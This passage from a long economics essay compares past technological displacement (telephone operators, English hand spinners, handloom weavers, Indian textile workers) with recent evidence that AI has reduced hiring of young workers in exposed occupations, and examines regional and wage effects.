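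A 1933 government survey gives more detail but covers only 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, mainly in shops, offices and private switchboards. The other 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterwards.

Young women who reached working age after the switch fared much better. They were as likely to have a job as those before them, but became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers instead. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as a sign that firms found new uses for the available workers. In the working-paper version, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) also reported that job advertisements for these occupations increased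 after the switch.

Restaurant jobs tended to pay less than jobs at the telephone exchange, though wage data for the period are limited. The loss of operators' jobs seems to have outweighed the new work in cities dominated by manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had cut demand.

The table puts these cases in order of speed. The yearly rates are calculated from the totals that Allen and Vipond give.

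| Occupation | Period | Fall in jobs | Average fall per year | Incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton handloom weavers | 1820–35 | 22% | 1.6% | Most could stay, at falling pay |
| Craft bootmakers, England | 1851–1911 | 69% | 1.9% | Men rarely displaced |
| Cotton handloom weavers | 1835–45 | 68% | 11% | A third or more left early |
| Young telephone operators, US | When a city switched to dial | 50–80% | Nearly all at once | Many out of work or in worse jobs ten years later |

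Some changes in bootmaking were faster than the average, such as the loss of the binders. But the table broadly supports Vipond's view that who bears the cost depends on the speed of adoption. She told Platypus Economics that slow change had let older bootmakers see out their careers, and that a much faster spread of AI might not.

### The 19 percent gap

The evidence on generative AI so far is mostly about entrants. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues published a revision of their payroll study, with data on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026.

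They found no sign that AI is destroying jobs across the economy. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Between 2022 and 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This shortfall was 15 percent in the data available a year earlier.

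Employers seem to have created this gap by hiring less. Since 2022, hiring and departures have slowed for workers of all ages. Young people in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave, and the drop was at least as large as for those in the least exposed jobs. If employers were dismissing them, departures would have risen. But a gap in hiring between exposed and unexposed young workers did open after 2022.

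The narrow age band supports the same conclusion. Someone who was 23 in November 2022 was 26 or 27 by June 2026, so nearly everyone in the original group had aged out of the band. The 11 percent fall mainly describes people who were still at school or college when ChatGPT came out and found fewer jobs than the group before them.

The type of AI use matters too. Using Anthropic's usage data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22 to 25 year olds fell by roughly 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase (a typical difference between occupations) in how often people handed whole tasks to Claude. The link weakened steadily with age. Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment grew slightly faster, by about 2.4 points, in occupations where people more often worked alongside Claude.

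One explanation is that AI is good at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, and worse at tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Beginners mostly offer codified knowledge. Firms also used to hire juniors for routine work that someone else could check, which suits AI well. The data fit this explanation only loosely. The link between codified knowledge and slower growth in young people's jobs is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of workers with degrees, so it may only show that graduates' jobs did badly.

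Starting salaries for young people hired into exposed jobs grew about as fast as those in other jobs. However, the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### Rival explanations

Critics objected to the study as soon as its first version came out in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways, and employers in 2022 also faced higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth, for firms present in the data since 2018.

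| Comparison allows for | Ages 22–25 | Ages 26–30 | Ages 35–40 | Ages 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −4.8 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −6.2 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −6.6 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −4.5 | +1.3 | −2.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −4.4 | +1.4 | −2.9 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. Higher rates hit construction hard, for example, but AI exposure there is low. The test is imperfect because its measure of sensitivity to rates is based on changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Office jobs may have reacted differently in 2022. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

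Remote work is a stronger rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Young people learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, and firms whose staff work from home may see less point in taking on beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the payroll data, most of the link survived. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and defined junior workers by role rather than age. Remote work and AI use may also be linked, since firms that adopted remote work early were more likely to adopt AI.

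Education is the most serious problem for attributing the gap to AI. Controlling for it halves the gap for young workers, and once all three factors are included, the remaining 8 points are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates in general, such as pandemic damage to their schooling. Or AI may be replacing what graduates learn, in which case controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. They also find a similar gap in jobs that few graduates do, which counts against education as the whole explanation.

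Young people's employment in exposed jobs was changing unusually even before ChatGPT. During the pandemic it rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, and it has since fallen by about 30. The fall had undone the boom by November 2022, and the remaining 17 points took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level, so the decline was more than a return to normal. But because the trend began before the technology, it is hard to know what would have happened without it.

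Fewer job openings overall could also hurt young workers most. American employers have recently dismissed few people and hired few. Experienced workers can stay in their jobs through such a period, but people leaving college need vacancies. The effect is greater in jobs exposed to AI, because many require a degree and so take most of their new workers at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that hiring of young people into exposed jobs fell by more than the overall slowdown would explain, and that 18- to 21-year-olds show a similar pattern.

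National surveys show a much smaller gap than the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell only 2.2 points behind the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data, and the true survey figure could be zero. The payroll sample contains mostly larger firms, so it would miss jobs that had moved to start-ups. But Tucker (2026) found the same general pattern by age and industry in separate administrative records at the Census Bureau, so the gap is unlikely to come only from which firms are in the payroll sample.

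Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in research that Brookings summarises, found that unemployment rose less among workers in occupations more exposed to AI. This is some evidence against harm, but unemployment figures for an occupation leave out people who never got into it.

The 19 percent figure also measures a gap between more and less exposed jobs, not the share of young people without work. Suppose exposed and unexposed jobs each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have gone into exposed jobs take unexposed ones instead. The groups become 90 and 110, a gap of 18 percent, although everyone still has a job. The payroll figures look much like this example. Total employment of 22 to 25 year olds fell by only 2 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. But employment of every older group grew, by as much as 11 percent for those aged 35 to 40, so young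 people moving into less exposed jobs is unlikely to be the full explanation.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) do not treat their paper or any other single study as definitive. They add that estimates comparing jobs within the same firm became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data. The evidence suggests that employers are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI and that AI probably explains some of this, but nobody yet knows how much.

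### Findings from other countries

Some research outside the United States has found no effect. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked a large survey on chatbot use to official records of pay and hours in eleven exposed occupations. They found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than one or two percent. Aldasoro and others (2026) found that adopting AI raised productivity at European firms without reducing employment in the short run.

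These results are hard to reconcile with widespread displacement, but they conflict less with the Stanford finding. The Danish estimates mainly describe people who already had jobs, and such workers are doing fine in the American data too. The Danish records also end in 2024, when AI systems could do much less on their own. In Britain, Klein Teeselink (2025) found that firms with more exposed staff had cut jobs, mostly junior ones. The American pattern may not hold elsewhere, because countries differ in labour law, hiring customs and speed of adoption.

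### Workers who lost a job

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has studied people who lost jobs exposed to AI, a group the hiring figures miss. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, the bank's economist Pierfrancesco Mei used a government survey that asks people every two years about jobs they lost involuntarily in the previous three years. His sample had more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025.

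Since 2025, people who lost AI-exposed jobs have needed roughly four more weeks to find work than people who lost other jobs. A year after the loss, their unemployment rate was also higher, by about 10 percentage points. The extra wait for a full-time job was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over and about three weeks for younger workers, who also held fewer temporary jobs before finding full-time work.

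This fits Goldman's earlier work on people who lost jobs to technology since 1979. Over the ten years after the loss, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings as other workers. Those who had spent less time in the lost job also did better, probably because fewer of their skills were tied to one occupation. The older telephone operators fared worst for much the same reason.

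The new comparison by age probably depends on a few hundred people, because an average of 1,500 in the sample lost a job each year and only some of them did exposed work. The difference between three weeks and five could easily be chance. The latest survey was in January 2026, so almost everyone who lost a job in 2025 had lost it less than a year earlier. The survey also cannot show why employers cut the jobs. Employers gave AI as the reason for 120,136 announced cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about a fifth of the total, but Brookings warns that a company would rather credit AI than admit it had hired too many people.

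Mei called the results for the under-35s encouraging, given the fears about recent graduates. But they are good news only for young people who already had a job, because the survey excludes graduates who have never been hired. The Goldman and Stanford findings are therefore compatible. Few workers in exposed jobs have lost them so far, but the older ones who do seem to suffer more, while reduced hiring mostly hurts the young.

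### Where the young go instead

The decline in entry that Vipond found among bootmakers seems to be happening again with AI. In the cotton mills, machines made experience less valuable, so owners hired young people instead of adults. AI so far appears to make experience more valuable and beginners less useful to firms. If that continues, firms will later be short of experienced people, because today's senior staff learned their trade in the junior jobs that firms are no longer filling.

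How much this harms young people depends on what other work they can find. When young men stayed out of craft bootmaking, the same industry was creating almost as many new jobs as it lost. Women too young to have been operators found work as typists and secretaries, but secretarial work is now highly exposed to AI, so it offers little help. Young people are moving into less exposed work, and Goldman found that more students are choosing degrees that lead to it. But today's weak hiring resembles conditions in the 1930s, when American cities failed to replace the operators' jobs.

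The people who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared are now in their late twenties. At firms that have been in the payroll data since 2021, employment of 26 to 30 year olds in the most exposed jobs is about 7 points behind the least exposed, compared with 19 points for 22 to 25 year olds. If the gap for the older group widens as recent graduates join it, the lost openings will have hurt their later employment as well as their chances of a first job.

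## Region: where old work was lost and new work appeared

When a city's telephone exchange switched to dial, young women who would once have become operators could usually find typing work in the same city. Most English hand spinners had no such option. The machines that replaced them were concentrated in a few districts, mostly in the north, and little new work appeared in the villages where the spinners lived.

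### Why spinning was everywhere and mills were not

Hand spinning could be done almost anywhere. According to the *Observations on the Loss of Woollen Spinning, 1794*, in Fordham's Modern History Sourcebook, a wheel cost two shillings and a reel three, and the merchant supplied the wool. Sheep grazed in nearly every parish, and most market towns had a wool dealer. A girl who had learned to spin could keep spinning wherever she later married or went into service.

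Wool is also light for its value, so merchants could send it a long way. John Sutcliffe, a manufacturer in Halifax, had spinners 20, 30 and even 40 miles away. He made up for the trouble by paying them a shilling less for spinning a warp that otherwise cost him just over six shillings.

Humphries and Schneider found that hand spinning was most common in East Anglia and the West Country, and later in Yorkshire and Lancashire, but they found records of it throughout Britain. Parliament's Worsted Acts of 1777 to 1791 also indicate how widespread it was. Styles explains in *Spinners and the Law* that the acts set up semi-official police forces in nearly a third of England's counties to catch spinners who cheated on the length of their yarn. Schneider estimated in his working paper that spinning employed up to a fifth of all women and children around 1770.

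Spinning mills needed fast rivers and later coal, which was expensive to transport to a village in Suffolk. Carting coal ten miles by road roughly doubled its price. In the early 1840s, a ton cost about 4 shillings at Leigh in Lancashire, 30 in much of the rural south and 40 in one Berkshire district.

Cotton mills were far more concentrated than spinning wheels had been. In 1838, 82 of the United Kingdom's 117 counties outside Lancashire had no cotton mill, counting Yorkshire's three ridings separately. By 1850 Lancashire had 66 percent of the country's cotton spindles but only 1.3 percent of its land, according to VoxEU's *Agglomeration explains Lancashire’s high-wage success*.

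The VoxEU article describes a statistical model of where the mills stood in 1838. Lancashire's early advantages were water power and poor farmland, because families in the hills could not live by farming alone and many were already making cloth. Other places had rivers and bad soil too, but Lancashire kept its lead through later advantages, mainly cheap coal and easy access to markets. In the model, Manchester and Preston would have had far fewer cotton workers if they had paid the average British price for coal or had only average access to customers.

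Mill owners also stayed because they had already spent money there. Quarry Bank Mill, near Manchester, installed steam engines in 1810 to help its water wheels through dry spells. Decades later it was still on the same site, though it ran almost entirely on steam and hardly needed the river. By then the district had machine makers, yarn dealers and workers who knew the trade, which a mill built elsewhere would have lacked. VoxEU reports that in the early twentieth century Lancashire could pay wages about a third higher than the rest of Britain and still undersell it.

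The model explains why the industry stayed better than why it came. It uses data from a single year, by which time the cotton industry had been growing in Lancashire for two generations. It measures access to markets partly by where people lived in 1801, and the mills had already drawn many of them there, so some of that access may be a result of the industry rather than a cause.

Glasgow had similar advantages. The Clyde supplied water power, coal was nearby, and the district already had many linen weavers and merchants with money from overseas trade.

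The West Riding of Yorkshire became the centre of the woollen industry long before steam. Historians working from wills and parish registers estimate that about 40 percent of the men making woollen cloth in England lived there by the middle of the eighteenth century, and 75 percent by 1817. The first steam-driven woollen factory in Leeds opened only in 1792 or 1793. Before then coal mattered mostly because it kept workers warm. Around 1760 it cost about a sixth as much near Halifax as in Norwich, so families near Halifax could live on lower wages, which made cloth cheaper to produce.

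### Regions that lost spinning and gained no mills

East Anglia and the West Country had been the main centres of the old industry, and both lost most of it. The number of men making cloth in Essex was already falling in the 1660s. Norfolk's began to fall after 1701 and Devon's after 1721. Suffolk had lost its own cloth trade earlier and survived by spinning yarn for Norwich's weavers, so when Norwich declined, the Suffolk spinners lost their main customers.

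Machinery therefore doesn't explain the whole regional loss. Yorkshire would probably have kept taking business from Norfolk even if nobody had invented the jenny. But machinery did change what happened to the spinners. While merchants needed every spinner they could find, a woman in a declining cloth county could still spin for a merchant from somewhere else. After the mills opened, merchants no longer needed every spinner, and some of the remaining Norwich manufacturers even bought their yarn from Yorkshire.

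Wages in the east fell before the work disappeared. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history of the period, reports that by the 1780s spinners in the eastern counties earned four pence a day, down from seven or eight pence forty years earlier. The earlier figure looks too high, since spinners in the account books of the 1750s averaged just under four pence. A decline is still plausible, though, and people at the time noticed it. In 1788 Thomas Pownall, a former colonial governor, urged manufacturers either to pay spinners enough to live on or to bring in machines.

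The West Country also lost ground because, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, spinning jennies and machines for preparing wool gave Yorkshire an advantage over Wiltshire. Gloucestershire held up best, because its clothiers made fine broadcloth that Yorkshire could not match. This gave its weavers some protection but its spinners much less, since mills could supply the yarn.

Some eastern weavers turned to silk. They earned less than the silk weavers of Spitalfields in London, and then Manchester and Macclesfield undersold both groups, so the eastern weavers lost this trade too. The silk weavers also paid more for fuel than their northern competitors. In the hard winter of 1838, a hundredweight of coal cost 26 pence in Spitalfields and 9 pence in Manchester.

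Schneider found no report of spinning in 1834 from any of the places he could match with reports from around 1770.

### Why so few spinners followed the work

Moving north would have solved the problem for some families. Lancashire farm wages were relatively low in the 1760s, but by the 1830s they were high compared with those in many farming counties. If labourers had moved freely from south to north, their arrival should have held northern wages down, and the resulting shortage of workers should have raised southern ones. The growing wage gap suggests that too few people moved to have this effect.

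The poor law is the best-known obstacle to moving for work. Each parish supported its own poor, and a person's "settlement" decided which parish that was. Under an act of 1662, officials could send back newcomers who seemed likely to need help. From 1795 they could do so only after a newcomer had asked for relief. A wife took her husband's settlement, so a spinner married to a Suffolk labourer could count on relief only in his parish. Adam Smith considered the system a serious barrier to anyone looking for work.

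Later historians have mostly thought settlement law was a smaller barrier than Smith did, because officials seldom troubled healthy single workers whom local employers wanted. Even on this view, it restricted former spinners more than other people, because parishes wanted to send home newcomers such as a widow with three children. The mills preferred young, single workers, who could move with little risk.

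But the law was probably a lesser obstacle than the lack of suitable jobs. Mills had little use for a farm labourer or a mother of small children. The *Observations* describes a visit to a machine room worked by about twenty girls, whose owner said he had no trouble finding more because poor parents nearby had no other work to give their daughters. Such an employer had no reason to bring in women from a hundred miles away. The *Observations* calculates that twenty girls now did the work of 2,000 women and children. This is a hostile visitor's guess and probably far too high for the machines of 1794, but even a tenth of that ratio would mean ten spinners out of work for every girl hired.

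Most people who moved to the Lancashire towns came from nearby counties, a short journey away, or from Ireland, where the need was desperate. Families in Essex were nearer to London, where a daughter could become a servant, and many probably chose that instead. Some of the south's surplus workers left their villages, but few ended up in the trade that had replaced their own.

### Spinners and weavers in India

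The largest losses may have been outside Britain. Before mechanisation, Britain imported cotton cloth from India, and British producers could not compete with it in an open market. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Britain was exporting cotton cloth to India. *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2008) reports that India had by then lost all its export market for textiles and much of its home market, mainly to Britain.

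They date the worst of the decline to between about 1750 and 1860, so it began before British machines could have had much effect. They attribute the early decline to the breakup of the Mughal empire and more frequent droughts, which made food more expensive. Workers then needed higher money wages to buy food, which raised the cost of Indian cloth. In the nineteenth century, they argue, cheap British goods were the main cause of the decline. Their argument rests on an economic model and on price records, which track costs but not the number of workers.

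Counting them is much harder. In the 1970s the economist Amiya Bagchi compared Francis Buchanan's survey of part of Bihar, made around 1810, with the census of 1901. He found that the share of people who depended on industry had fallen by more than half, mostly because hand spinners had disappeared. Critics replied that Buchanan's figures were rough and that many of his spinners worked only a few hours a day, so the two sources did not measure the same thing. Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, gives a similar warning about Buchanan's records of south India. Some historians had used them to argue that people there were well off, but Nagar found that this argument depends on implausible assumptions about how many people worked in each occupation.

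There are no production figures for Bengal, so Ray (2009), in *Identifying the woes of the cotton textile industry in Bengal*, used the industry's sales and its consumption of raw materials instead of occupational counts. He concluded that the decline began in the mid-1820s, later than most historians had thought, and was slow at first. By 1860 the industry had lost about 563,000 jobs and shrunk by about 28 percent.

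That figure, for a single region of India, is more than twice the peak number of cotton handloom weavers in all of Britain. If jobs fell in proportion to output, the industry had employed around two million people. Jobs may not have fallen in proportion, because spinners lost work much faster than weavers, and spinning a pound of yarn took many more hours than weaving it.

Nagar (2026), in *Indian deindustrialization revisited*, made new estimates for 1800 to 1940 from the amount of cotton used and plausible figures for output per worker. These estimates, like the counts of British spinners, depend heavily on the assumed output per worker. Roy (2011), in *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940*, used similar cotton data to estimate how much cloth Indians made and bought.

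Historians agree much more about who lost. Hand spinning in India nearly vanished, while handloom weaving survived into the twentieth century and beyond. This is because spinners bought cotton, or received it from a merchant, and sold yarn, while weavers bought yarn and sold cloth. The prices below are invented but follow the pattern of the period, when machine-made yarn became much cheaper and cloth somewhat cheaper.

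| For one piece of cloth | Before machine yarn | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the raw cotton | 2 | 2 |
| Price of the yarn | 6 | 3 |
| Price of the cloth | 10 | 7 |
| Left for the spinner (yarn minus cotton) | 4 | 1 |
| Left for the weaver (cloth minus yarn) | 4 | 4 |

The spinner's earnings fall by three-quarters, while the weaver earns as much as before because the lower price of yarn offsets the lower price of cloth. In practice the two prices did not fall together, and weavers in many places earned less. But weavers could keep working by using British yarn, which did not benefit spinners.

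Cloth also varies more than yarn. An Indian weaver could make a sari with a particular border for a local market that Lancashire did not know how to serve. Ray found that Bengal's industry survived at the top and the bottom of the home market, and Roy's *The Crafts and Capitalism* argues that handmade textiles requiring a lot of skill survived competition from machines on a large scale. Some weavers adopted better tools, and Nagar finds that output per worker in handloom weaving grew considerably in the early twentieth century. British weavers also gained from cheap yarn, but they lived next to the power looms and sold much the same cloth.

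The regional effects depend partly on whether the spinners' work went abroad or to machines. Ray accepts that British trade policy depressed Bengal's exports but thinks technical progress in Britain explains the decline better. Nagar (2024) used a model of the Indian economy to separate the effects of trade from those of technology, and found that technology was the main influence on employment. India had its own cotton mills from the 1850s, and they would have put hand spinners out of work even without British yarn. But without trade, the replacement jobs and the profits would have been in India. A tariff might have brought the mills to Bombay sooner, but it would have done little for a woman spinning in a village in Bihar.

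### Where exposure to AI is highest

Industrial robots went mostly into factories that made cars, metal goods and electronics. In the United States, the places most exposed to them were manufacturing areas, especially in the Midwest. Generative AI affects office work, so its effects fall in different places.

Manning and colleagues cite seven earlier studies that all found exposure to AI to be highest in well-paid white-collar jobs that require education after high school. These jobs are concentrated in large cities. In their own figures, highly exposed workers who are well placed to cope with losing a job are most concentrated in technology centres such as San Jose and Seattle. Exposed workers who are poorly placed to cope make up a larger share of employment in college towns and state capitals than elsewhere, because those places have many clerks.

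The occupations on their list help explain this. They include court, municipal and licence clerks, payroll clerks and secretaries, whom governments and universities employ in large numbers wherever they are. A state capital with 50,000 workers may process as many kinds of form as one with a million. A town with 20,000 jobs and the highest share of workers in this group in the study, 6.9 percent, would have about 1,400 of them, while a metropolitan area with a million jobs and the lowest share, 2.4 percent, would have 24,000.

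The contrast between cities and small towns partly results from how the adaptive capacity index is calculated. The index gives higher scores to occupations whose workers live in dense labour markets, so occupations common in places like San Jose score well partly because of where their workers live.

The index also gives each occupation a single score, so a clerk in Laramie, Wyoming, gets the same score as a clerk in Chicago. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that two office clerks may have very different alternatives where they live. The map therefore shows where clerical jobs are, but little about how a particular town's clerks would manage without them. It probably understates the trouble in small towns, because if half of the 1,400 clerks in the example lost their jobs within a year or two, they would be competing with one another for the town's other jobs.

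Newer ratings may place even more AI exposure in large cities. The exposure ratings and local employment figures both date from 2023. When Mouchel and colleagues re-rated occupations, exposure fell for office and administrative work and rose for paralegals and market research analysts, who mostly work in cities.

### Whether exposed places lose

A map of exposure to automation cannot show which places will lose and which will gain. In 1770, Lancashire and Suffolk would have looked much the same on such a map, because both had many women working at spinning wheels whom the jenny and the water frame could replace. Lancashire became the richest textile district in the world because the new work settled there, while Suffolk became a farming county.

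San Jose and Seattle look like candidates for Lancashire's role. They already have the AI companies, engineers and investors, and people in these industries tend to gather where others are. A software developer there who loses one job has many other employers nearby. But Lancashire's mills needed hundreds of thousands of ordinary workers, while AI companies employ few people for their size. Their data centres are often in the countryside and need few staff once built. A city could become the centre of the AI industry and still have fewer jobs for junior programmers, accountants and paralegals than it has now.

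Large cities with many exposed jobs and no AI industry face a different risk. Their banks, law firms and insurers may grow if cheaper services bring in more customers, or they may serve the same customers with half the staff. The cotton precedent is encouraging only for products that people buy much more of when the price falls, and insurance claims processing seems unlikely to be one of them.

In college towns and state capitals, the employer matters more. A university or state government does not close because a rival is cheaper, and it is usually slow to change how it works. Its clerks therefore have more time, and many posts can be cut as people retire. But demand does not grow when the work becomes cheaper. For example, a state that can issue licences at half the cost will not issue more of them.

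Moving to better opportunities is easier now than it was for a labourer's wife in 1790, when a parish could send her home. But clerical workers are relatively old, and Manning and colleagues note that older workers are less likely to relocate, retrain or change occupation. In one study they cite, people aged 55 to 64 who lost jobs in the Great Recession were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work afterwards than those aged 35 to 44. Housing is another obstacle, since the cities with the most alternative jobs are often the most expensive to move to. A secretary who owns a house in a town with falling demand may not be able to sell it for enough to buy a home in Seattle.

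### Countries that sell office work

Countries with more office work are also more exposed. The ILO puts a much larger share of jobs in its highest-risk group in rich countries than worldwide, so poorer countries look relatively safe on average. Some of them are more exposed than that average suggests because they do office work for rich countries. Millions of people in India and more than a million in the Philippines answer customers' calls, process invoices and insurance claims, or write and maintain software for foreign companies.

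Their position resembles that of hand spinners in the putting-out system. An outsourcing contract already divides the work into pieces that a client can specify in writing, send far away and pay for by the call or hour, which makes the work relatively easy to hand over to a program. Just as a clothier could give out less wool, an American bank that wants fewer calls answered can let a contract in Manila expire without dismissing anyone.

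Low wages offer workers some protection, for the same reason that Ulster's linen weavers kept their handlooms into the 1840s. Suppose a program can do an hour of an agent's work for $2. A company would save $18 an hour by replacing an American who costs $20, but only $2 by replacing someone abroad who costs $4. If the program cost $5 an hour, the company would still save money by replacing the American but not the foreign agent. However, the price of a given AI task has tended to fall quickly, so this protection could be gone in a few years.

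AI may also send work to these countries before it takes work away. A program that drafts replies in fluent English, or supplies the right answer while a customer is still talking, makes an inexperienced agent in a low-wage country a closer substitute for an experienced one in Ohio. Foreign workers would then gain at the expense of Americans. In the United States, customer service representatives were among the AI-exposed occupations that lost the most jobs between May 2024 and May 2025, but some of those jobs may have moved abroad. Only employment figures from both the United States and the countries receiving the work could show how many disappeared altogether.

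Company announcements are a poor guide to where jobs have been lost. Suppose a call-centre company has 50,000 agents and three in ten leave each year, which would not be unusual in that industry. If it replaces only 10,000 of the 15,000 who leave, its workforce shrinks by a tenth in a year without any announcement. Another company may announce that it is cutting 5,000 jobs because of AI but hire 5,000 people for other contracts, so the number it employs doesn't change.

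Headcount at the end of each year is a much better measure, though industry totals can still mislead. They usually combine call centres with software and back-office services, so growth in one can hide a fall in another. Young people can also lose out when a total stops growing. Indian software companies have long hired large numbers of new graduates each year, and if they stop, the loss falls on those who would have been hired, as with young Americans in jobs exposed to AI.

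The history of Indian textiles suggests that outsourcing workers who sell local knowledge would hold out longer than those who do standard tasks. Hand spinners sold a standard product, and cheap yarn from elsewhere replaced it. Weavers used the cheap yarn to make cloth that outsiders could not easily copy. A support agent who resets passwords is in the spinners' position. A firm that uses AI to write routine code and sells its knowledge of how an Indian hospital or a Philippine bank operates is closer to the weavers' position. The parallel is loose, because the weavers had a large home market to fall back on, while much of the outsourcing industry was built to serve customers abroad.

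### What distance does now

In the 1790s a water wheel or steam engine drove all the machines in a building, so the new work could be done only there, and a woman living in Suffolk could not tend a spindle in Manchester. Today an office worker in Laramie can use the same AI model as one in San Francisco on the day it is released.

This should spread the gains from using AI more widely than the gains from cotton machinery, at least among people who still have jobs where they can use it. It also removes the delay that protected distant workers. Wool and flax mechanised later than cotton, so some villages kept spinning by hand long after others had lost the work. Software does not need a river for power, as early mills did, so clerical workers in every county could feel the effects within a few years of one another. Some employers will adopt AI more slowly than others, but location will be only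 one of many reasons.

Remote work may not solve the spinners' problem for displaced clerks. A clerk who loses her job in a small town can now apply for one in a distant city without moving, but jobs that can be done entirely from home consist of receiving, changing and sending information, which is what AI agents do best. The paid projects in the Remote Labor Index are all of this kind, and the best agents already complete about two-fifths of them acceptably. She would also be competing with applicants from elsewhere, including countries where pay is much lower.

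Most of the jobs that AI threatens least, such as nursing, building and repair work, require a person to be in a particular place. A displaced clerk's prospects may therefore depend more on her own town than on the national job market. A college town with a growing hospital could absorb many of its clerks if they could afford to train. In a state capital with few other employers, clerks may be in the same position as the Suffolk villagers, unable to move easily to places that have work.

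## Wages of the workers whose tasks were mechanised

Workers who keep their jobs can still lose from a new technology if their pay falls. Most cotton handloom weavers went on weaving through the 1810s and 1820s, but their average earnings fell from about 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, according to a wage series compiled by the statistician George Wood in 1910 and used by Acemoglu and Johnson. Before that, the weavers had benefited greatly from the spinning machines that ruined the hand spinners.

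### How cheap yarn raised weavers' pay

When Arthur Young visited Manchester in 1768, weavers there earned about 70 percent of a building labourer's wage. Allen estimates that between 1793 and 1817 they earned on average 93 percent more than they would have if that ratio had lasted. Cheap machine-made yarn had created a shortage of weavers, which raised their wages. By the early nineteenth century about one in ten British men wove cotton.

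Allen checks reports of weavers' earnings against the prices of yarn and cloth, since a merchant could pay for weaving only what was left of the cloth's price after yarn and other costs. A good weaver made about two 29-yard pieces a week of a standard cotton cloth used for printing. Between 1800 and 1817 a piece sold for about 300 pence and contained about 189 pence worth of yarn, which left 111 pence for the weaver and everything else.

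Allen calculates that if weavers had still earned 70 percent of a labourer's wage, the same piece would have sold for 245 pence. The cloth would have been 18 percent cheaper, and the weaver would have earned about half as much. Yarn made up most of the price, so a modest change in the price of cloth could double or halve a weaver's income unless the price of yarn moved with it.

Historians disagree about when weavers' period of high wages ended. Allen has this golden age lasting until 1817, while Acemoglu and Johnson date it to about 1780 to 1800. The end date probably varied by type of cloth. Weavers of coarse cloth did well around 1780 but earned little more than labourers by the end of the 1780s, and the rate for weaving muslin at Bolton was falling from 1800.

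### What pulled pay down, and when

The power loom is the usual explanation for the collapse in weavers' wages, but the dates do not fit it well. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's short summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, attributes the collapse to the spread of power looms through Britain between 1800 and 1820.

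| Year | Handloom weaver's pay, pence a week | Cloth woven by power | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 | about 0% | 184,000 |
| 1815 | about 165 | about 5% | about 220,000 |
| 1820 | 99 | 10% | 240,000 |
| 1830 | 75 | 55% (in 1832) | 227,000 (in 1832) |

Handloom weavers earned an estimated 165 pence in 1815, based on Acemoglu and Johnson's average of 150 pence for all cotton workers and factory pay of around 120. On that estimate, about half of the fall in weavers' pay between 1806 and 1820 had happened by 1815, when people still wove about 95 percent of the cloth by hand.

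This early fall was partly due to high pay attracting newcomers to cotton weaving, which was easy to learn and cost little to start. The number of handloom weavers rose by 56,000, or 30 percent, between 1806 and 1820. In the west of Scotland, weavers also had to compete with immigrants from Ireland. Cottontown, a local history site for Blackburn, describes merchants who cut their rates as cloth piled up.

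War and slumps explain more of the fall in weavers' earnings. The long wars with France disrupted exports, on which the cotton trade depended heavily, and Allen's figures show a dip in earnings after fighting resumed in 1803. *The Industrial Revolution*, the older history, states that machinery did not cause weavers' wartime distress because the power loom was "still in its infancy". It adds that low pay delayed the machine, since manufacturers had little reason to buy expensive looms when hand weaving was so cheap. Allen argues that high pay made the first power looms worth using. Both accounts can be true if high pay brought the loom into use around 1802 and falling pay then slowed its spread. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813.

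Weavers' incomes fell after the Napoleonic Wars ended. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce estimates that a weaving family of six near Colne in Lancashire earned 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 24 shillings in 1817. Power looms were spreading then, but far too slowly to have caused so large a fall in three years.

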